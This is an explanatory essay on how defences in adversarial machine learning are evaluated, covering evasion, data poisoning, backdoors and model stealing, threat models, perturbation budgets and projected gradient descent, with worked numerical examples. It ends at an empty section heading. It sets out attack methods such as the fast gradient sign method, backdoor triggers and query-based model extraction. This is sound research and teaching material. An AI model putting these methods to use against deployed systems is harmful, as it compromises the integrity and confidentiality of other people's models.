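# How defences in adversarial machine learning are evaluated: threat models, adaptive attacks and the case of model stealing

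## Attacks on machine-learning models and the problem of testing a defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) traces the field back to statistical spam filters, which attackers defeated by rewording their messages or by feeding the filter misleading training examples. Work on neural networks followed, much of it on image classifiers. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the service around it that is meant to make some attack fail. Researchers have proposed many defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that most papers proposing defences against the most studied kind of attack soon turn out to be wrong. It attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence.

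### Classifiers, loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network takes the photograph as a list of numbers, so a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 brightness values. The network outputs a score for each class, usually scaled so that the scores behave like probabilities and add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest score. For example, a network that gives a picture the scores 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox predicts "cat". Some commercial services return all the scores, also known as confidence values, and others return only the predicted class.

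The network's scores depend on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which are set during training. Training needs examples with known correct labels. It also needs a loss, a function that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the correct label is cat, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, if it is fox. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the total loss over all the examples. It uses the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that shows how fast the loss rises or falls when each parameter changes a little.

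An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and treating the pixels as the things to adjust. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, positive where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on nothing more than the signs of those entries:

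x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and ε a small number. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. They named this the fast gradient sign method. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

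Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why shifts too small to notice can matter. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attack shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, so the small effects add up. If there are n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the attack can move the sum by ε·m·n. For example, with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 per pixel (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), the sum moves by 3.92. In logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns such a sum into a probability, this is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 0.13.

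### Four kinds of attack

That was an example of evasion, in which an attacker changes the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily. Much smaller changes can be enough for photographs. The best-known picture in the field, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, shows a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice.

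In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data used to train the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' mail which words are typical of spam. Their attacker sends emails full of ordinary English words, in one version an entire dictionary. The victim's system correctly files these emails as spam and trains on them, so it learns to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to hold back legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. The percentage understates how much text the attacker had to send, because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they held six to seven times as many words as all the genuine training mail together.

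A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that makes a model err when a chosen trigger appears in the input, so the attacker acts both during training and afterwards. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network that recognises American road signs. The dishonest trainer adds copies of the training pictures with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on each sign, and labels the stop signs among them as speed limits. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On clean pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This attack, like the spam attack, uses data poisoning, but its aim is different because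 the model must still work well when the trigger is absent.

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is copying a model's behaviour or internals without permission, usually by querying it. It happens at test time and leaves the model unchanged. The model under attack is the target model, and an attacker who wants its behaviour trains an imitation, the substitute model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied a logistic regression model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. (They had trained the victim themselves, in their own account.)

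To see how that attack works, suppose the model has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β)), where w₁, w₂ and β are secret. Then ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation.

- The input (0, 0) returns 0.5, so β is 0.
- The input (1, 0) returns 0.731, so w₁ is 1.
- The input (0, 1) returns 0.269, so w₂ is −1.

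Recovering the whole model takes three queries if it has two features, and d + 1 queries if it has d features. If the service returns only the predicted class, the attacker has no equations to solve and must search for the boundary between classes instead. Tramèr and colleagues found that this could take up to 100 times as many queries.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) sort these attacks by what they damage. Poisoning damages availability by making the model too poor to use. Evasion and backdoors damage integrity, because particular outputs go wrong while general performance holds up. Stealing damages confidentiality. These categories overlap in practice. For example, someone who steals a good copy of a spam filter can use it to work out how to evade the original.

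### Average case and worst case

A classifier is usually tested by measuring its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Because this is an average, a random sample estimates it well. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures right, its true accuracy is very probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%. This estimate holds for future inputs only if they come from the same source as the test pictures.

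An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the inputs. To call a model secure is to claim that no attack within some stated limits succeeds, and a claim about every attack is not a claim about an average. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case version for evasion as an expected loss with a maximum inside it. Next to the ordinary average it looks like this:

average case: E[ L(f(x), y) ]

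worst case: E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

Both expressions average over pictures, which the tester can estimate by sampling. The maximum is harder because it requires finding the most damaging permitted change to each picture. Even if each of 784 pixels could only go up or down by ε, there would be about 10²³⁶ versions of a single picture to check. Carlini and colleagues conclude that researchers usually can't compute the quantity exactly and have to approximate it by attacking the model.

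Carlini and colleagues also use a simple example to show why random testing is inadequate here. If a system fails on one input in a billion, the chance of seeing even one failure in a million random tests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%. A 95% chance of seeing one would take about three billion tests. That failure rate might be acceptable if failures happened only by accident, but an attacker who can work out which input causes the failure can send it and succeed every time. They add that testing against a deliberate attack is useful even when no attacker is expected, because if someone trying hard to make a system fail cannot do it, that is strong evidence that chance will not do it either.

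Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker for the same reason. In the linear example above, the attack moved the sum by 3.92. Random shifts of the same size, half of them up and half down, would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.14. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, an unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. A network trained on images with random noise of the same size added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

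It is harder to judge how reassuring that 17.9% is, because it shows only that one attack failed on 82.1% of the images, and a better attack might succeed on many of those. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed one proves very little, so the result of any attack is only an upper bound on the model's robustness. The fast gradient sign method is a weak basis for such a bound. Carlini and colleagues warn that it was never meant for judging defences, and that some defences stop it almost completely but remain open to other attacks. They add that attacks very often fail because the researcher made a correctable mistake in applying them. This is awkward for researchers who test their own defence, since a bug in their attack code makes the defence look better.

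A mathematical proof can establish a minimum level of robustness. According to Carlini and colleagues, though, such proofs usually cover only specific examples, often require a network designed with the proof in mind, and in 2019 guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

A security test should report clean accuracy alongside robustness, because a defence can make a model more robust by making it useless. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is immune to evasion in the sense that no change to the input alters its output. But on a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right only 10% of the time, with or without an attacker.

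Clean accuracy alone is misleading for backdoors, because the customer's validation pictures contain no trigger and the attacker has built the model to do well on such pictures. Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the network Gu and colleagues built lost only about three percentage points of average clean accuracy, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, though not necessarily of a backdoor.

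The same logic should apply to model stealing. If a defender reports that the best substitute model agreed with the target on only 60% of inputs, that result covers only the attacks tried in the experiment, and a stronger attack might achieve higher agreement with the same number of queries.

### The claim about model stealing

All of this depends on specifying which attacks are permitted. For example, 650 queries may be many or few depending on whether the service returns confidence values, so results from two papers that make different assumptions about this don't measure the same thing.

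In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) claim that research on model stealing has neglected the problem of testing a defence. They write in their review of related work that evasion research has clear threat models, which state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They say that both evasion and backdoor research also have guidelines for evaluating defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For model stealing, they know of no such threat model and no best practices for evaluation. Their claim deserves an independent check because it also motivates their own paper, which offers both.

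The claim that the field has no precise threat model is too strong if read literally. Tramèr and colleagues set out a threat model for their attacks in 2016, and Grosse and colleagues give model stealing its own row in a table of attackers' knowledge, capabilities and goals. Kathrin Grosse also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The version worth testing is the more plausible reading, that the field's papers do not share a precise threat model.

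Oliynyk and colleagues' claims about evasion and backdoors need checking too. Evasion does seem to be the more mature field. Wang and Luan's survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), leaves out classical adversarial attacks because others have covered them so thoroughly. But a large literature can still contain bad tests. For backdoors, Oliynyk and colleagues cite only Tan and Shokri (2020), whose title is about bypassing backdoor detectors and sounds more like an attack than a set of guidelines. The guidelines they credit to both fields are also for evaluating defences, while their own recommendations are mainly for evaluating attacks, and a field could have good rules for one and none for the other.

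## What a threat model specifies

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what the attacker can do. For example, a spammer might want to get an advertisement into an inbox, know which words the filter treats as suspicious, and be able to add up to 20 words before the advertisement stops working. A security claim covers only attackers who fit the threat model. Researchers took about a decade to specify goal, knowledge and capability together, and in the early papers they mostly just assumed what the attacker knew.

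### The spammer who knows everything

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word they add to a message.

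Suppose a message is 3 points above the threshold, and the spammer can add "syntax" (worth −1.4), "phonology" (−1.1) and "abstract" (−0.8). No two of these words are enough, but all three lower the total by 3.3, so the message gets through at a cost of 3, for a profit of 17.

The spammer needs to know every score to do this sum. Dalvi and colleagues assume this, and concede that it is unlikely in practice. They tested the attack on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer had added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. The spammer had the same goal and knowledge in both attacks, so the difference comes mainly from what the spammer could change.

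Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to account for the disguise, and it missed only 93 of the messages with added words. This result assumes that the spammer knows everything about the ordinary filter but doesn't know it has been replaced. They also tried a repeated game, in which the spammer learned from the new filter's decisions after each round. The filter's performance then swung between two levels and never settled.

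### The spammer who has to ask

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how many queries an attacker would need without it. Their attacker can send any message to a spam filter and see whether the filter blocks it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and wants to find a message that gets through while departing as little as possible from the spammer's ideal advertisement. The attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as the square of the number of features.

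For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attack looks for the points where the answer flips. Suppose the secret rule is to block whenever 2x₁ + 4x₂ > 8.

- The attacker keeps x₂ at 0, varies x₁ and finds that the answer flips at 4.
- The attacker steps back to x₁ = 3 and raises x₂ until the answer flips again, at 0.5.
- Half a unit of x₂ did the work of one unit of x₁, so x₂ must have twice the weight.

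The attacker now has the rule x₁ + 2x₂ > 4, which is the secret rule divided by two and gives the same answer on every input. Finding each flip takes few queries because each query can halve the interval that contains it. Ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

This is also model stealing. Lowd and Meek write that their attacker aims only to evade the classifier, not to model it perfectly, but for this kind of classifier their method estimates the weights in order to find small changes to the input that evade detection. Eleven years later, Tramèr and colleagues had to do the same search for the boundary when they tried to copy models that return only a class.

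A filter can be hard to copy but easy to evade when its features only record whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given word ever affects such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case, and making an exact copy may be infeasible. But if all word changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

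They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, an attacker working with 1,000 common English words needed a median of 25,000 queries and changed a median of 34 words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 queries and 23 changed words. These figures exclude the 16% of runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's output. Whether 25,000 test messages is a lot depends on whether anyone is watching the test account, so there is good reason to include the number of queries in the threat model.

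### Sorting attacks by type

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy with three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in.

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the finished model.
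- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack is content with any error of the right kind.
- Security violation: the errors that an attack causes damage either integrity or availability.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. An evasion attack is exploratory and aimed at integrity. Model stealing does not fit naturally into these categories, because it need not cause any errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) partly addressed this by adding privacy as a third kind of violation. But it describes that violation as a loss of secrecy or privacy for the system's users, and the main victim of model stealing is the model's owner.

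Huang and colleagues also call the influence axis the attacker's capability, and the other two axes together amount to the attacker's goal. No axis covers the attacker's knowledge, and Barreno and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they describe as standard security practice. They note that such an attacker might need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the state of the model, while one who doesn't know the algorithm might have to search the whole input space.

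### The attack on PDF malware detectors

Goal, knowledge and capability all appear under those names in Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013. Their targets are classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's internal structure. A classifier computes a score g(x) from the counts x, and flags the file if the score is not below zero. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

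minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

Here d is the total number of added keywords and d_max is the most the attacker may add. The condition x ≥ x⁰ means that counts can only go up. It is imposed because adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them without corrupting the file is hard. The attacker wants the lowest possible score, not just one below zero, because the defender could move the threshold slightly and stop a file that only just gets through. To find a low score, the attack uses gradient descent on g.

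An attacker with perfect knowledge can compute g directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the keywords and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the parameters. This attacker collects 100 other PDFs, gets the target model to label them, and trains a substitute model on the results. The attacker then looks for a file that fools the substitute, hoping that it will also fool the target.

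Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as d_max rose from 0 to 50. At 0 this is an ordinary accuracy test. An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always evade a linear support vector machine, which weights the keyword counts and adds them up, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized.

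A support vector machine with a curved boundary was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust still. But this apparent robustness was largely due to a weakness in the attack. Around many malicious files the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, which gave the attack a direction to follow where the gradient was near zero. The neural networks became much easier to evade, as did some of the curved support vector machines, while the attack on the linear ones got slower. Both versions of the attack fell under the same threat model, which determines which attacks are allowed but leaves the tester to find the effective ones.

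Without the extra term, attacks with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than those with perfect knowledge, though I would not read too much into the word "limited".

The 100 files came from the same collection as the training data, and the attacker knew the keyword list and the type of classifier. Using the target's labels rather than the correct ones made little difference, because the target labelled almost all of the files correctly.

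### Knowledge as a list

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, put the attacker's knowledge in a general form:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who lacks one of these has to use a substitute, such as similar data or a guess at the algorithm. The usual names for levels of access depend on which of the four the attacker has and which are substitutes.

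| Access | Training data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Parameters w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, substitute data | stand-in | known | known | stand-in |
| Grey-box, substitute data and algorithm | stand-in | known | stand-in | stand-in |
| Black-box | stand-in | stand-in | stand-in | stand-in |

Even the attacker in the last row knows something. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and if the classifier sorts animals, its training data must have been pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli add that an attacker who knew nothing about the features would fail. Some malware detectors, for example, analyse only what a program does when it runs, so inserting code that never runs has no effect on them.

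They divide the goal into the kind of violation, the inputs that the attacker cares about, and whether any wrong answer will do or only a particular one. Model stealing now has a place, under privacy. Capability covers whether the attacker can touch the training data and which changes to the inputs are possible. In these terms, the threat model of the PDF attacker with limited knowledge looks like this:

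- Violation: integrity, since a malicious file should pass as legitimate.
- Inputs: any malicious file, with no particular victim.
- Error: the label "legitimate", which is the only wrong answer available.
- Training data: unknown, but the attacker has 100 files from the same source.
- Features: known.
- Algorithm: known.
- Parameters: unknown, so the attacker estimates them by training a substitute model.
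- Influence: test files only.
- Permitted changes: up to d_max added keywords and no deletions.
- Queries: one label for each of the 100 files.

With this list, a defender can make a claim that others can check, for example that the detector misses at most 5% of malicious files when d_max is 10.

### Why a claim needs all three parts

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either trivially false or impossible to falsify. For example, the claim that a detector resists evasion is trivially false if it means that the detector resists every attacker, since an attacker who can overwrite the detector's parameters will defeat it. If it means only that the detector resists reasonable attackers, the detector's author can dismiss any successful attack as unreasonable, so no experiment can refute the claim.

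A threat model must specify how much the attacker can change, as well as the attacker's goal. Suppose a company claims that its linear detector stops criminals from getting malicious PDFs past it, even if they know the model completely. A researcher then gets a malicious PDF past it by adding ten keywords. The company can reply that it meant criminals who add no more than three, because the claim sets no limit. The claim could also refer to criminals who add none, in which case the company has promised only ordinary accuracy, or to criminals who add a thousand, a version the company would be unlikely to want to defend.

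The dilemma is a little too neat. If the researcher had needed only one keyword, few people would have accepted the company's excuse, so a cheap enough attack can refute even a vague claim. Nor does the company have to pick a single limit. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots performance against the strength of the attack, so that a reader who worries about ten keywords can look up the value at ten. But a curve still needs a unit on its horizontal axis. The company would have to say that its attacker adds keywords, and what this attacker knows. (For images the unit is usually a distance between pictures, which brings problems of its own.)

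A low success rate for one attack does not replace a threat model. According to Biggio and Roli, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a PDF detector with a curved boundary in 2013 and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. The attack succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files, and they suspected that the curved boundary was the reason. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

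### What the labels leave out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that aims to standardise this vocabulary. The 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). The definition also includes attackers who know about the defence. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and perhaps the ability to send queries, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between.

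An attacker who downloads a model with public parameters but secret training data is hard to classify under this scheme. Vassilev and colleagues give knowledge of the model without its training data as an example of grey-box access. But lacking that data doesn't weaken the fast gradient sign method, which needs only the model, the picture and its label. For evasion, it makes more sense to call this attacker white-box.

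Their list of capabilities has six entries: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, limits on control of the training labels, and query access. Capability and knowledge overlap, because an attacker can use query access to learn about the model. Lowd and Meek's attacker, for example, recovered the model's weights by querying it.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that the division into white-box and black-box is too coarse for comparing attacks. They sort what an attacker may know into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Within each category, they rank one piece of information above another if an attacker could efficiently compute the second from the first. Confidence scores rank above predicted classes, for instance, because anyone who sees all the scores can pick out the highest. Some pairs can't be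 ranked, such as a network's architecture and its scores on a given picture, because neither reveals the other.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply this to five attackers from a well-known paper on projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step and keeps the total change within the permitted limit. The paper calls three of the five black-box. In their table, all three have the target's training data and its original training procedure, and two also know its architecture. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who sees only whether a message gets through, is also black-box. A defence that stops the spammer may do nothing against an attacker who can train a near-copy of the target.

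Their survey of published attacks gives some idea of how much attacks with the same label can differ. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one attack that used only the predicted classes fooled undefended networks 99% of the time on average. Three attacks that used the training data and training procedure, without querying the target, had average success rates between 72% and 93%. These figures are a poor guide to how much each kind of information helps an attacker, because the attacks allowed different changes to the pictures and one paper did not specify its limit.

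That missing limit complicates the contrast Oliynyk and colleagues draw between model stealing and an evasion literature with clear threat models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum argue that evasion research has neglected the attacker's knowledge and that its threat models are hard to compare. Evasion researchers have shared a vocabulary for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities since at least 2013, but they have not always used it to specify the attacker precisely.

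## The perturbation budget and what it leaves out

Research on image classifiers usually reduces the attacker's capability to one number, the perturbation budget, written ε. The tester chooses how to measure the distance between two pictures and sets ε, and the attacker may then submit any picture within that distance of the original. In the attack on PDF detectors, d_max played the same role, but the attacker was also not allowed to delete anything.

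A budget lets testers check a classifier's answers on millions of altered pictures without anyone looking at them. Carlini and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this, that a small enough change doesn't alter an input's true class, so any picture within ε of a cat picture still shows a cat. The assumption fails if ε is too large. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, and nobody could tell what it used to show.

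### Three distances

Write the attacker's change as δ = x′ − x, with one entry per pixel. Most papers measure its size with one of the ℓp distances, usually one of these:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel, but none of them by more than 0.1.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.
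- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much.

Carlini and colleagues note that the right choice of norm depends on the task, and suggest ℓ0 for features that are either present or absent. An ℓ∞ budget would be useless for such features because every change to one has size 1.

A linear classifier with three features, each between 0 and 1, shows how much the choice matters. It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and predicts "cat" if the score is positive. The input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has a score of 0.6.

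Under ℓ∞, the attacker's best move is to lower x₁ and x₃ and raise x₂, each by the full ε. The score falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε, so the worst score is 0.6 − 3.5ε. If ε is 0.1, the worst score is 0.25 and the prediction is still "cat". If ε is 0.2, it is −0.1 and the prediction flips. The worst score reaches zero when ε is about 0.17.

Under ℓ2, the attacker reaches the boundary with the smallest change by altering each feature in proportion to its weight. The size of that change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.6/√(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.26. The change is roughly (−0.23, +0.11, −0.06), and its first entry exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

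Under ℓ0, changing one feature is enough: raising x₂ to 1 brings the score to −0.3, which is past the boundary. Changing x₁ alone is not enough, even though it has the largest weight, because lowering it all the way to 0 only brings the score to 0, which is on the boundary.

### Two measures of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness. One is the worst-case expected loss set out earlier, E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]. The other is the average size of the smallest successful change, where D is the chosen distance:

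E[ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ that f gets wrong

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error. Subtracting it from 1 gives robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Measuring the average smallest change requires no budget, because the tester runs the attack until it succeeds and records the size of the change. Some papers report the median instead of the average.

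The average change needed to fool a model and its robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank two models differently. Suppose that fooling model P on three test pictures takes changes of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, while fooling model Q takes 0.15 each time. P has the larger average, 0.2 against 0.15, but with a budget of 0.1 its robust accuracy is only one third, while Q's is 100%. P's average is larger only because one of its pictures is very hard to attack.

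A weak attack inflates robust accuracy, and it also inflates the average smallest change, because the changes it finds are larger than necessary.

Papers also differ in whether they include pictures the model already gets wrong without an attack. If a model gets 80 of 100 pictures right and an attack fools it on 40 of those 80, its robust accuracy is 40% over all 100 pictures. A paper that counts only the 80 could report 50%.

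### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to estimate robust accuracy is projected gradient descent, which Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, credits to Aleksander Mądry and colleagues. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss.) For an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting picture within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
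3. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Bring any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Durgule uses 20 rounds, with α equal to a quarter of ε.
6. Start again from other random pictures, and count the model as robust on this input only if every run fails. Durgule uses three runs.

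In symbols, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection.

In the linear example, with ε = 0.2, α = 0.05 and the original input as the starting point, the score goes from 0.6 to 0.425, 0.25, 0.075 and −0.1. A fifth step would take every feature past the budget, so the projection would undo it. A single fast gradient sign step of 0.2 would reach the same point, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along, and it helps to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The attack can still get stuck where the gradient is close to zero, as the attack on PDF detectors did.

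### When two figures are comparable

A robust accuracy of 60% means little without the dataset, the distance and ε. A second classifier, with the score 2x₁ − 0.2, also predicts "cat" for the input above, with a score of 0.4. It uses only one feature, so the attacker has to move x₁ by 0.2 to reach the boundary, whether the distance is ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

| | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
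|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 2x₁ − 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The one-feature classifier is more robust on this input under ℓ∞, and the three-feature classifier is more robust under ℓ2. Two papers using different norms could therefore rank these classifiers in opposite orders and both be correct.

The same caution applies to attacks on published defences. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 may teach the field something useful, but they do not count it as breaking the defence, because the claim did not cover such changes. Changing all 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, almost twice the claimed limit.

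The effect of a given ε depends on the dataset. A change of 0.3 per pixel leaves a white digit on a black background easy to read, but it could make the subject of a low-contrast photograph unrecognisable. Even on one dataset, a model that does better than another at a small ε may do worse at a large one, so some attack suites report results as a curve over ε.

### Attackers with no reason to respect the budget

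So far the budget has been a matter of measurement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that it doesn't describe any real attacker. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random input from the data, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model makes an error. These rules would suit an attacker whose changes must be impossible to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need that, and did not find a compelling one. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

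| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter and still be watchable |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Any input with the necessary content | Spam or malware |
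| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The papers' most common justification was that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works against every classifier and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing stop signs, since the wind sometimes blows signs over.

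They also argue that ℓp distances are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but the distance is usually large. An extreme case is a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. The shift switches every pixel between black and white, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible, but the picture still looks like the same stripes.

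A larger ε would not solve this. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence by Mądry and colleagues for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. They left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the rest of the background as much as they liked. The digits were still legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. A budget large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also let the attacker turn one digit into another, so no model could classify every permitted image correctly.

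A defence may even help an attacker who submits unmodified inputs and waits for an error, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed lower accuracy on clean inputs, so the attack succeeds more often against models with these defences than against undefended ones.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight this deserves. He thinks it also matters whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. The paper reprints a comparison in which one defended model beats the undefended one only if attackers who stay within the budget are present at least 7.1% of the time. A spam filter seems likely to face attackers that often, but a phone app that identifies garden plants probably faces them far less.

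### Evidence from working systems

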